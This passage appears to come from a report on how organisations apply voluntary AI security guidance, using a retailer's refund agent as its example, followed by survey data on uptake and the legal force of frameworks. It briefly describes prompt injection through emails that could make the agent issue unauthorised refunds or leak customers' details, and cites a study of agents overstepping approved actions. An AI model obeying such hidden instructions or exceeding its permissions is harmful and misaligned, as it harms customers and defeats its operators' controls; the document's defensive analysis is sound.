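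The developers also have to decide where to put the limit. The quickest way is to write it into the agent's instructions, but *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026) reports that many such instruction files define what an agent should do without defining what it should not do. Even a clear prohibition would be weak, because a prompt injection in a customer's email could override it. The retailer instead puts the limit in the payment system, which blocks an automatic refund of £51 regardless of the model's input. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes.

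Some recommendations can't become rules of this kind. Koch reserves automatic enforcement for cases where the software can observe the relevant facts before the action and the rule leaves little to judgement. The retailer's software can enforce "no more than £50", but a person would need to review a sample of decisions to check that the system follows "treat customers fairly". Least privilege also doesn't determine whether a refund is deserved, because a dishonest customer with a real order can still claim that a parcel never came.

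### Naming an owner and setting the evidence

The retailer makes its head of customer service the owner of the control. The owner can change the limit, switch the agent off and accept the losses that remain. A developer maintains the permissions, and the finance team checks the daily totals.

An owner without that authority could do little more than report problems. Simons and Broniatowski explored this by having a language model play four roles at a consumer lender that was applying NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. All 120 answers received full marks for turning the framework into activities suited to the role. A model then judged whether the activities would improve the organisation's ability to see problems, decide what to do and correct them. All 30 answers from the simulated top executive passed, compared with 18 of 30 from the line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from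 the system's owner.

The employees were not real, and the researchers do not claim to predict how real ones would behave. The scoring also partly determined the result, because it rewarded links to authority and senior roles have more authority by definition. The result still describes a plausible failure at the retailer, where a developer might notice strange refunds on a Saturday and have no power to stop them.

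The retailer needs a log and a test as evidence. The payment system writes the log, since the agencies advise against giving agents write access to logs. Each entry records the time, the email, the order, the amount requested, the decision and the credential used. If a clerk approved the refund, the entry includes the clerk's name.

The developers test the control by sending requests directly to the payment system with the agent's credential. If they only emailed the agent, the model might happen not to attempt a forbidden refund, which would leave the limit untested. The payment system should accept a refund of £50 and send one of £51 to a clerk. It should reject a second refund on the same order and any refund on another customer's order. After forty refunds of £50 in a day, it should send the next request to a clerk. The developers also try to open an unrelated email thread, which should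 fail. Finally, they test the whole system by emailing the agent a complaint with hidden instructions to refund a different order.

The tests have to run again after every change, or a software update could remove the limit without anyone noticing. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes this approach for the EU AI Act, where requirements become tests that run before every deployment and leave a record for each article of the Act.

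Human approval needs testing as well. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they receive from AI agents. How closely people examined a request depended partly on their trust in the agent and on time pressure, and the researchers warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped. The retailer could slip a few bad requests into the clerks' queue each month and count how many they approve.

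### Recording what the organisation rejected

A client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), advises organisations to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". Such records are also useful in daily work, because without them a new engineer can't tell whether a missing control was left out deliberately or by mistake.

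| Recommendation | Decision | Reason and substitute | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Adopted in part | Refunds up to £50 are an acceptable loss; the agent still reads personal data, one thread at a time | After six months |
| Have the agent prove that it is running unmodified code | Not adopted | The supplier doesn't support it; short-lived credentials and limits in the payment system instead | At contract renewal |
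| Use a second agent to check new tasks against policy | Not adopted | The payment system checks fixed rules, and a second model could fall for the same hidden instructions | After any incident |

The review dates are easy to leave out, but without one the retailer could keep citing the supplier's missing feature long after the supplier had added it.

### A second reading with weaker controls

In an appendix to *Careful adoption*, the agencies describe least privilege differently, as the minimum access "required for each role". Many companies already attach permissions to jobs, so the retailer could reasonably give the agent the existing customer-service role. The agent would have its own account, but it could read the shared mailbox, open any order and refund up to £500, just as the clerks can. The head of customer service would own the control, the payment system would log each refund,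 and a test would confirm that the agent can't open the payroll system.

There are practical reasons for this reading. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, access limited to each task has been the ideal since a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, but companies settled for role-based access because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. The law firm Reed Smith also sets a broad limit in its summary of the guidance, advising that AI systems should have no more access than "needed for the AI use-case". A use case such as "customer service" could cover almost everything a customer service team does.

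Suppose an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the model follows them. With the narrow permissions, the worst direct result is an undeserved refund of up to £50 to the card that paid for the order. With the customer-service role, the agent could search the mailbox for other customers' details, send them to the attacker, and issue refunds of £500 on one order after another. In either case, the retailer could record least privilege as implemented.

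The narrow reading fits the agencies' advice better. Immediately after the line about roles, they tell organisations to limit access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed, and to withdraw extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. But the role-based reading takes less work to set up, and it is still an improvement on an administrator's account. Because the guidance is non-binding, no authority will normally decide which reading is correct. An auditor or business partner can find out which one the retailer adopted by asking for the list of permissions.

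### How practitioners interpret such documents

An experiment could test how often organisations settle for the weaker reading by giving several companies the same security recommendation and comparing the controls they write. The available interview studies cover related subjects, mainly trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act, but they still offer evidence about who does the interpreting and under what pressures.

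For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues held one-hour structured interviews with fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cyber security, three in data analytics, and others in areas such as marketing operations and customer support. Ten described departments that worked in isolation, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some said that departments saw compliance as paperwork and wanted another department to handle it. Technical staff talked more about weaknesses in systems, whereas non-technical staff tended to place responsibility with outside suppliers or the compliance department. A developer and a customer service manager at the retailer could therefore read the same recommendation and each expect the other to act on it.

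Participants also said that compliance checks dealt mainly with whether documentation existed and less with its quality. Some bonuses depended on obtaining certificates, which gives staff a reason to prefer whichever interpretation is easiest to satisfy. These complaints come from a small group that the researchers found through their own professional networks, and it included no machine-learning engineers. The researchers recorded what people said about their workplaces and did not inspect any controls. The figure of ten out of fifteen is therefore not an estimate for industry as a whole.

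Newer studies focus on the teams that do the work. Schrader and colleagues turned the AI Act into twelve items for software teams and asked eleven practitioners about them in a survey and in interviews averaging half an hour. The practitioners found the items understandable and relevant, but how feasible they seemed depended on the organisation's maturity. The researchers recommend building the items into a team's existing routines, such as its list of conditions that software must meet before it counts as finished. The retailer could add its refund tests to that list. However, a single researcher coded the interviews, and most participants were managers, coaches or consultants who were judging whether the items could work rather than reporting on months of use.

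Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos had closer access, because Jarvers was both a researcher and the startup's AI governance officer. The company had about ten people in development and related roles. In a workshop, staff considered fourteen requirements drawn from the AI Act and proposed ways to meet them. They thought that some matched their own priorities and that their current work already satisfied others. They saw the rest as administrative overhead, especially requirements that existed mainly so that someone could verify compliance. This is a study of one small company by one of its own employees, with an outside researcher helping to run the workshop. Still, developers might dismiss the retailer's refund log as the same kind of box-ticking. They may take more care over it if the clerks also use it to answer customers who ask about their refunds.

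## How many organisations know and use the guidance

The retailer in the refund example had found and read the guidance. Many organisations never do, and some that read it change nothing. "Uptake" of a document can mean that organisations have heard of it, refer to it in their work, have changed a practice because of it, or are more secure as a result. A manager who remembers the title of the UK Code from a newsletter has heard of it but may not use it.

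The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the two most relevant surveys. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) includes answers from 50 firms that sell security for AI systems. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a joint project with the Home Office, covers a representative sample of 2,112 businesses across all sectors.

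| Measure | AI security suppliers | UK businesses in general |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard of the guidance | 92% know the AI Code when prompted | No question on the AI Code; 22% know a similar code on software when prompted |
| Referring to it | 50% when creating or selling services; 16% with clients | No question on the AI Code; 4% named a government or public source of security advice |
| Changing practice because of it | Only expected influence, 6.1 out of 10 on average | 38% of those aware of any government cyber guidance |
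| Being more secure as a result | No measure | No measure |

All of these figures are British and come from interviews completed by the end of January 2026, before *Careful adoption* and the Key Practices were published.

### Firms that sell AI security

Pye Tait Consulting ran the supplier survey for DSIT from 26 November 2025 to 30 January 2026. It contacted 127 AI security firms and 50 took part. A director or another senior manager answered for most of them. Another government study had counted 111 such firms in the UK, so the respondents may make up nearly half of the UK's AI security firms.

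The order of the questions affects how much weight to give each answer. Pye Tait first asked what guidelines the firms refer to when they create or sell services, without mentioning the Code. Half of the firms mentioned it anyway, and 48% mentioned the ETSI standard based on it. Slightly more mentioned guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre (58%) or their own internal processes (54%). When Pye Tait then asked directly whether they had heard of the Code, 92% said yes, and 48% claimed to know it in detail. DSIT's description of the documents as "already being well-used" is generous, given that only 16% of the firms, or about eight, said they referred to the Code when dealing with clients.

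The 50% figure is more reliable than the 92%, because respondents had to name the Code without prompting. When asked about it by title, some security consultants may have said yes because the title sounded plausible or because they did not want to admit in a government survey that they had never heard of a government code. ETSI adopted its standard twelve days after the survey opened, so any firm counted in the 48% that mentioned the standard before then must have meant a draft or an earlier version.

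These firms are also the most likely to know the Code, because they sell security. DSIT promoted the survey in its own cyber security newsletter, which would tend to reach firms that already follow government announcements. It acknowledges that suppliers may give flattering answers when the client is the government, although it has no direct evidence that they did. Pye Tait surveyed only 50 firms from a market of 111, and those firms volunteered. Even a random sample of that size would give the 50% figure a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

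### What suppliers expect the Code to change

Pye Tait asked the firms that knew the Code or the standard to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they expected it to influence the way they design, develop or market their services. The average among AI security firms was 6.1 and the most common score was 5. In a parallel survey of 200 software security firms, the average for the same question about the government's Software Security Code of Practice was 6.0.

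These scores are forecasts, and the reasons suppliers gave for them make them even weaker evidence of change. Pye Tait found largely similar reasons in both groups of suppliers. Many of those who gave a score of 8 or more expected the codes to raise standards across the industry, or used them as a reference point for their own services. But many also said that the codes reinforced what they already did. DSIT concludes that for these firms the codes act "less as a catalyst for change and more as a validation". A supplier that had changed nothing could therefore give the same high score as one that had redesigned its services.

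Firms that gave middling scores mostly found the codes helpful but not transformative. Some couldn't tell whether the codes contained anything new. Others repeated the complaint from the UK consultation that high-level wording is hard to implement, and a few AI firms thought that customers' needs and technical realities might outweigh any broad guidance. Some firms that gave low scores said that businesses "have their own ways of working" or that the codes were too basic for advanced security work. Others already followed OWASP, had overseas clients who cared more about international standards, or saw no demand from customers. A few AI firms gave a low score because they didn't know the Code well, so their scores reflect its publicity more than its content.

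Pye Tait also asked suppliers what they sell, summarising the Code's principles without naming the Code. Of the AI security firms, 78% said that a primary aim of a service was to help clients evaluate threats and manage risks. But 27% offered no help with disposing of data and models, the subject of the principle that the government added after its consultation. An organisation that wants outside help with the whole Code may need more than one supplier.

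It may also need a large budget. Suppliers said that 37% of their AI security services cost a typical client £50,000 or more a year, and that 35% were free. DSIT infers from the range of prices in both markets that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. That seems optimistic for AI, and the researchers asked only suppliers. Cost might well be a barrier for the small shop in Sotiropoulos's scenario, unless one of the free services met its needs.

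### Businesses that use AI

Among businesses interviewed for the Breaches Survey between August and December 2025, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. DSIT asked this combined 31% whether they had specific cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI. Of this group, 24% said yes, and another 31% had no such practices and no plans for any. DSIT describes a further 38% as planning to introduce practices within a year, but the answer in the questionnaire was the weaker "we may implement these in the next 12 months", according to the survey's technical report.

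About 7% of all UK businesses had security practices for AI (24% of 31%). Most of the other 93% had no AI to secure, or believed they had none, so the low figure does not mean that 93% of businesses failed to secure their AI.

The 24% also covers businesses that are only considering AI, so the rate among businesses that use it may be different. Those still considering it have less reason to have rules because they haven't bought anything yet. If none of them had rules, the whole 7.4% would fall within the 25% of businesses that were using or adopting AI, and the rate among that 25% would be about 30%. If the businesses still adopting AI had none either, the rate among established users would be about 35%. Both rates are upper limits. Cautious businesses may write their rules before they choose a product, and if many did so, the rate among users would be below 24%. On any of these assumptions,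 at least 17% of all businesses were using or adopting AI without saying that they had security practices for it.

The sampling error is small by comparison. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) found the statistics clear and insightful but recommended that DSIT state margins of error more plainly. A rough calculation from the survey's effective sample size gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for the 24% and between one and two for the 7%.

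A larger uncertainty is that respondents may not have known about all the AI use in their business. DSIT asked about AI tools "at any level and for any task", and 45% of businesses said that AI was not relevant to them. In a small business, the respondent was often the owner or office manager, who may not know that a colleague drafts letters with a chatbot. A business is unlikely to have security practices for AI use it doesn't know about, so the share of AI-using businesses with such practices is probably lower than the survey suggests.

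A business could also answer "yes" because it had one rule against pasting customer data into ChatGPT, or because it had done everything the retailer did for its refund agent. The answer does not show where the practices came from. DSIT read respondents a list of government schemes and guidance and asked which they recognised. The AI Code was not on the list, so the survey does not measure how many ordinary businesses have heard of it.

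The nearest substitute for the AI Code is the Software Security Code of Practice. When prompted, 22% of businesses recognised it, compared with 81% of the software security suppliers in Pye Tait's survey. Recognition was 51% among large businesses and 21% among those with fewer than ten employees. If awareness of the AI Code follows a similar pattern, 92% of suppliers could know it while most of their potential customers do not.

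Even 22% may be too high. The government published the software code only in May 2025 and wrote it for companies that develop or sell software. Yet more businesses claimed to know it than Cyber Essentials (17%), a much older government-backed certificate for basic security controls. Some respondents may have recognised the words "software", "security" and "code" rather than the document itself.

### From awareness to change

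DSIT also asked businesses what they had changed after seeing or hearing government guidance on cyber security in general. Of the businesses that recognised at least one item on the list, 38% had made at least one change and 46% had done nothing. Since 58% of all businesses recognised an item, about 22% of all businesses had made a change that they attributed to government guidance. Among businesses that recognised an item, the most common change was hiring an outside security provider (10%). Fewer had trained staff, reconfigured firewalls or bought antivirus software.

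A year earlier, 38% of businesses recognised anything on the list, and 39% of those had done nothing. Awareness rose by half, but the proportion of aware businesses that did nothing also grew. This may be partly because DSIT had added two codes of practice to the list, giving respondents more titles to recognise. People who only faintly remember a document are also less likely to have acted on it.

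Conversely, businesses often do what guidance recommends without having heard of it. Cyber Essentials requires technical controls in five areas, such as firewalls and software updates. In the Breaches Survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five, but only 17% had heard of the scheme and 5% held the certificate. So at least 7% of businesses had the controls without knowing about Cyber Essentials. The guidance may have influenced some of them indirectly, through an IT provider that knows the scheme. But crediting a document with every business whose practice matches it would overstate its effect. The same applies to the 24% with security practices for AI.

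The survey can't show whether guidance made businesses more secure. Large businesses know the guidance best, yet 69% of them reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of the smallest. Large businesses may attract more attacks and notice more of them.

### Why organisations adopt guidance or ignore it

Ipsos, which carried out the Breaches Survey, also held 44 longer interviews with organisations that had taken part. Many smaller businesses said they left security to their IT provider, and one owner of a very small firm had asked family for advice. When DSIT asked businesses in the main survey where they had looked for security advice in the past year, 27% mentioned outside consultants or providers, and 4% mentioned any government or public source.

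A small business may follow guidance it has never seen if its supplier has read it. The 16% of AI security firms that raise the Code with clients are therefore more important than they first appear. This figure only partly measures the Code's indirect use, because a supplier could build the Code's provisions into a service without naming it, and most small businesses use a general IT provider rather than an AI security specialist.

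Some interviewees had looked at government guidance and thought it was meant for larger organisations with systems they didn't have. They wanted a simple step-by-step guide. A manager at a medium-sized business wondered whether there was "a saturation point" for government advice. Some businesses weren't sure whether messages that appeared to come from the government were genuine.

Some organisations knew what was recommended but did not or could not do it. One medium-sized wholesale or retail business bought a customer database that doesn't support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The interviewee had pointed this out before the purchase. A large manufacturer could not meet the requirements of Cyber Essentials because its machines run on old software. Suppliers of AI security said their less interested clients most often had other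 priorities, underestimated the chance of a breach or thought their existing measures were enough.

Organisations that obtained Cyber Essentials often did so because clients or insurers asked for it. One charity said that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without the certificate. Another had never found the standard very useful but was considering the stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, as "a means to an end". Others valued the content. A medium-sized transport or storage company used the scheme to check that it had done the basics without making work harder for its staff. An organisation that already had Plus said the process exposed gaps it might otherwise have missed.

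AI guidance seems to have less of this commercial pull so far. Seven in ten AI security suppliers said much stronger demand from clients would encourage them to offer more services, and about half said the same of legislation. In autumn 2025, a large travel and tourism business told Ipsos that the government "needs to establish a standard [AI] framework", although the UK government had published its AI Code that January. The interviewee may not have heard of the Code, or may have wanted something with legal force.

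### The Cyber Resilience Pledge

The UK government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, launched in July 2026, shows how large companies respond to a voluntary request on cyber security, although it is not about AI. Signatories promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, register for a free warning service from the National Cyber Security Centre, and take a risk-based approach to requiring Cyber Essentials from their suppliers. According to The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms*, fewer than 15 of Britain's 350 largest listed companies (at most 4%) had signed at the launch. Eight months earlier, ministers had written to the chair and chief executive of every one of these companies.

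Of the pledge's 70 founding signatories, 20 were strategic suppliers to the government, which had invited them through a separate charter. DSIT did not answer when The Record asked whether signing affected their contracts. Some of the other signatories were small security consultancies, for which signing the pledge is much like advertising.

On 20 July the government added 25 signatories, including Tesco, Serco, Harrods and many small technology and security firms, according to govdiff (2026), a website that tracks changes to government pages. By mid-September there were more than 140, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). The launch figure is now out of date, but it is still a fair measure of how companies responded to the ministers' letter.

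A company that hasn't signed may still be secure. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, considered the number of signatories low but told The Record that most of the 350 companies probably meet an equivalent standard already. He asked why they would go through Cyber Essentials when many hold certificates with far more controls. That is a good reason not to seek the certificate but a weaker reason not to sign, because the pledge also concerns the security of suppliers, many of which are much smaller. In its *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Pack*, the UK government tells signatories to publish the declaration on their website within two months and to report publicly on their progress every year. A company could do everything in the pledge and still prefer not to make a public promise that customers and journalists can check.

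Cyber Essentials itself has done better. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations obtained a record 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, an increase of 20%. DSIT's estimates imply that the population it surveyed contains about 1.4 million businesses, so there were a little over four certificates for every hundred businesses. Some certificates went to charities and other organisations, but the count is close enough to the 5% in the Breaches Survey to suggest that businesses were not greatly exaggerating. The increase also coincided with pressure from customers, as the proportion of large businesses that require Cyber Essentials from at least some suppliers rose from 10% to 26% in a year.

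## How voluntary guidance gains force through law, contracts and standards

AI security guidance can gain force when a customer copies a recommendation into a contract, a judge uses it to decide whether a company was careless, or a standards body rewrites it as requirements that an auditor can check. Similarly, a large business that requires Cyber Essentials from its suppliers makes a voluntary certificate a condition of the sale.

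### Reasonable security

Suppose the retailer in the refund example gave its agent the clerks' permissions, and an attacker used hidden text in an email to make the agent send out other customers' details. A customer who suffered identity fraud as a result might sue for negligence. She would normally have to prove that the retailer owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable business would have, and that this caused her loss. Guidance mainly helps a court decide how much care was reasonable.

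No statute lists the permissions that a reasonable business gives an AI agent. The customer's lawyer could therefore show the court *Careful adoption*, in which agencies from five countries advise organisations to limit an agent's access. The court doesn't have to follow that advice, but the document is evidence that experts knew of the danger before the attack and that a safeguard existed.

American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose narrower permissions would have cost the retailer £8,000 and removed a one-in-twenty chance of a £400,000 loss. P × L is £20,000, so the retailer should have paid for them. If the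 chance had been one in a hundred, P × L would be £4,000 and the omission would look reasonable. Nobody knows the probability of such an attack that precisely, which is one reason lawyers turn to what experts recommended at the time. English courts weigh similar factors without the formula.

Fifteen years earlier, Hand had rejected a company's defence that most of its competitors didn't take the precaution either. In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges up the American east coast when two of the barges sank in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Hand's court held the tugs liable, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Custom is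 therefore evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides whether the care was reasonable.

This matters for AI because security practices for it are still uncommon. A company could truthfully tell a court that its competitors hadn't restricted their agents either, but that excuse is weaker when national agencies have published the precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could still find a company careless if it followed every recommendation but left out a cheap and obvious precaution that the guidance didn't mention. Departing from guidance isn't always negligent either. The retailer, for example, had a good reason for not using a second agent to check new tasks, and it wrote the reason down.

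Regulators apply similar tests. UK data protection law requires "appropriate" security given the state of the art, the cost and the risk, and published guidance is a natural place to look for the state of the art. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings cases against companies that fail to maintain reasonable software practices. Bryan Choi notes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2025) that the FTC has tried to distil "reasonable" or "minimal" security principles from these cases. Critics object that the FTC doesn't provide rules in advance, so a company may learn what was reasonable only after the FTC has accused it.

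### Safe harbours in Ohio, Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects organisations that followed a named framework. It reduces uncertainty because a company knows beforehand which documents will count in its favour. Ohio, Texas and Colorado named NIST documents in such rules. The protection is narrower than the term suggests, and Colorado has since repealed its version.

| State | Status in December 2026 | What a company has to show | Main limit |
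|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | In force | A written security programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | Covers only tort claims over data breaches |
| Texas | In force since January 2026 | Discovery of the violation by a listed method; for internal review, also substantial compliance with a recognised AI framework | Covers only the state's own AI law, which has no general security duty |
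| Colorado | Repealed before it took effect | Discovery and cure of the violation, plus compliance with NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an accepted alternative | The replacement law has no such defence |

Ohio passed its Data Protection Act in 2018. The current text, in the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives a business an affirmative defence if it can prove that it met the conditions. The business must have a written programme of administrative, technical and physical safeguards and comply with it in practice. The programme must reasonably conform to the current version of a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Its scale depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of the information, the cost of security tools and the resources available. When a final revision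 of a framework is published, the business has one year to conform to it. NIST published a new version of the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024, so businesses relying on it had until February 2025.

If the retailer also traded in Ohio, the defence might help it against claims from customers whose details the agent leaked. It wouldn't help against a business partner suing for breach of contract, because it covers only torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. It also wouldn't apply to fraudulent refunds if the attacker took no personal data.

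None of the frameworks on Ohio's list is specifically about AI, but *Careful adoption* could still affect whether a company qualifies. The company's programme must also be designed to protect information against "any anticipated threats or hazards", and a customer's lawyer could argue that businesses should have anticipated prompt injection once national agencies had warned about it.

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) bans particular uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it, after giving the company 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers incurable.

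The statute protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review route requires the defendant to comply substantially with a recognised framework, such as NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework. A company that finds a violation by attacking its own system can therefore qualify without ever having followed a framework, but following the profile isn't enough if the company first learns of the violation from the attorney general. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the protection more broadly, telling clients that the law offers a safe harbour for "substantial compliance" with recognised frameworks.

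Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024 and since repealed, had a more demanding defence. IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher, wrote before the repeal that a company had to discover and cure its violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. The company also had to comply with both the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework or one chosen by the attorney general. The defence applied only in cases brought by the attorney general.

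Colorado's original AI Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, so no company ever used it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to cure a violation if a cure seems possible, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Complying with the new law is not a defence under any other law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it.

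The loss of the defence is less serious because, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains, the new law also drops the duty of reasonable care, where companies would most have wanted a defence. The law now mainly requires companies to tell consumers when automated systems influence important decisions about them. But a company that bought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly for its value in Colorado would have wasted its money.

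### Choi's case against NIST frameworks as a legal standard

Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks lawmakers who write NIST's frameworks into liability rules have misunderstood them. A legal standard of care has to separate careful from careless conduct. He argues that NIST's frameworks can't do this because they let each organisation choose its own measures and targets, so almost any organisation can say it has adopted one.

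Choi's clearest example is an item in the 2018 version of the Cybersecurity Framework, under which organisations fix newly found vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. The item refers to three controls in a longer NIST catalogue. These controls leave each organisation to fill in what to monitor and how often, when to update its risk assessment and how quickly to fix a flaw. One company could allow seven days for a fix and another could allow a year. Knowing that both companies use the framework would not help a judge decide whether a six-month delay was careless. Choi finds the same problem in the AI Risk Management Framework, which Saparning also criticised for lacking thresholds.

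He also doubts that a court should treat failure to follow a framework as proof of carelessness, since there is no clear evidence that organisations that ignore the frameworks have worse outcomes. He cites critics who called an earlier NIST-based programme for federal agencies a "paperwork drill" and noted that security incidents rose by more than 1,120% between 2006 and 2014. That rise is weak evidence against the programme, because attackers may have become more active and agencies may have become better at noticing incidents.

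Choi explains NIST's approach through the agency's history. In 1965 Congress told NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to develop uniform federal standards for data-processing equipment. After ten years it had published only 27, although it had spent nearly four-fifths of its direct funding on the work. Most covered simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for states and counties. NIST later invested heavily in standards for the programming language COBOL, but the industry moved to newer languages such as C. When it tried to standardise software testing, it could recommend little beyond having each vendor write its own test plan.

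Encryption was an exception. In 2001 NIST published a new encryption standard, chosen through an open competition, and industry adopted it widely. NIST had also successfully certified encryption products and COBOL compilers, because a laboratory can check whether a single component behaves as specified. Choi concludes that no agency can codify a consensus on how to build secure software in general, because experts haven't reached one. The US Department of Defense had more power over its suppliers but did little better. It required them to use the programming language Ada, but many projects ignored or manipulated the rule, and after fifteen years Ada accounted for about 2% of the software market.

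NIST may also be flexible because it wants to avoid stifling innovation, or to attract companies first and raise its demands later. Choi replies that NIST has studied software standards for more than half a century and didn't use revisions of the Cybersecurity Framework to introduce objective measures. Another possible explanation is that industry has too much influence, especially since Congress told federal agencies in 1995 to prefer standards from private bodies. Choi points out that agencies may still write their own standards where no suitable private one exists, and that NIST's software standards lacked uniformity even when the agency was at its most powerful.

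### The case for using the frameworks anyway

A judge who ignored NIST's frameworks would not have a more precise rule to apply, because "reasonable care" is an open-ended test in every field. Courts routinely use expert opinion to decide what it requires. Choi cites two legal studies that are more favourable to the frameworks than he is. William McGeveran sees broad agreement among security experts on the core of a duty to protect data. Scott Shackelford and colleagues found that state laws seem to be converging on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and a list of controls from the Center for Internet Security. A company that knows which documents a court is likely to consult can at least plan and budget for them.

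Ohio's law also addresses part of Choi's objection, because it requires a business to comply with its own written programme. A company that wrote "seven days" and then took six months would lose the defence. The case is harder if the company wrote "one year". Its programme must still "reasonably conform" to the framework and suit its size and resources, so a court would have to decide whether a year was reasonable, which is the question the safe harbour was supposed to settle.

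Choi's argument is therefore convincing against automatic immunity for anyone who adopts a framework, but less so against using guidance as one piece of evidence among others, particularly when the recommendation is specific. For example, the Key Practices, which NIST and its partners published after Choi wrote, advise a strict allowlist of network addresses for agents, and a court could easily check whether a developer had one. Choi also expected that AI might suit measurable standards better than most software, because its core methods are mathematical and relatively few people practise them.

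Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky propose a different approach, an "inverse safe harbor" that would make developers automatically liable for listed worst practices. For AI agents, the list might begin with administrator credentials that never expire. Experts could agree that this is bad practice even if they disagree about the best design, so the list should be easier to write than a full standard of care. It would also leave companies free to choose among reasonable designs.

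### Contracts, public buyers and insurers

Suppliers are more likely to encounter guidance in a contract than in a court case. The UK Code recommends that system operators analyse their logs. In the invented example below, a hospital buying an appointment chatbot makes this a contractual obligation for the small company that will supply and run it.

| Stage | Wording | If the supplier doesn't do it |
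|---|---|---|
| UK Code | Operators "should" analyse logs | No penalty |
| Tender | "Explain how you analyse logs" | It scores fewer points and may lose the sale |
| Contract | "The supplier must review logs weekly and report suspicious activity within 24 hours" | The hospital can claim damages and may be able to end the contract |
| Subcontract | The supplier's hosting company must do the same | The supplier can claim against the host, but still answers to the hospital |

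The hospital has also chosen a weekly review and a 24-hour deadline, details that the Code left open. If the contract said only that the supplier "must comply with the Code", the two sides could argue about whether the recommendations had become compulsory along with the requirements. A supplier should settle this before signing, while it can still negotiate the price or refuse a measure that doesn't suit its product.

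A contract binds only the parties to it, so a patient usually couldn't enforce the hospital's logging clause. The hospital itself may never check whether anyone reads the logs. Many contracts also cap what a supplier has to pay, and the law may limit how far companies can pass losses to each other. For example, Colorado's new statute voids most clauses that would make a developer or deployer pay for the other's unlawful discrimination through automated decisions.

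Governments can require their suppliers to meet standards that they don't impose on everyone. The UK government has required Cyber Essentials for some of its contracts since 2014. According to Dhiman, US federal agencies increasingly treat NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as an expected baseline, including in procurement. Companies that depend on federal contracts may therefore have little choice but to follow the framework, though companies that never sell to the government can still ignore it.

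Choi doubts that procurement can do much more than that. NIST has no power to enforce its own documents, so enforcement falls to the White House budget office, which sets purchasing policy. The government can cancel a contract, bar a supplier from future work or, in extreme cases, prosecute the supplier under the False Claims Act for deceiving it. These remedies matter most for custom-built software, where federal spending dominates, and less in the mass market, where the government is only one customer among many. Choi also cites a 2024 article by Jim Dempsey, Steven Lipner and James Lewis, who found that the government had so far shown little capacity to enforce contractors' security assurances.

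The wording of guidance also matters in procurement because it affects how easily a prosecutor can prove a supplier's statement false under the False Claims Act. A statement that the supplier "follows the AI Risk Management Framework" is hard to prove false because the framework has no minimum requirements, but an engineer can check a statement that every agent credential expires within an hour.

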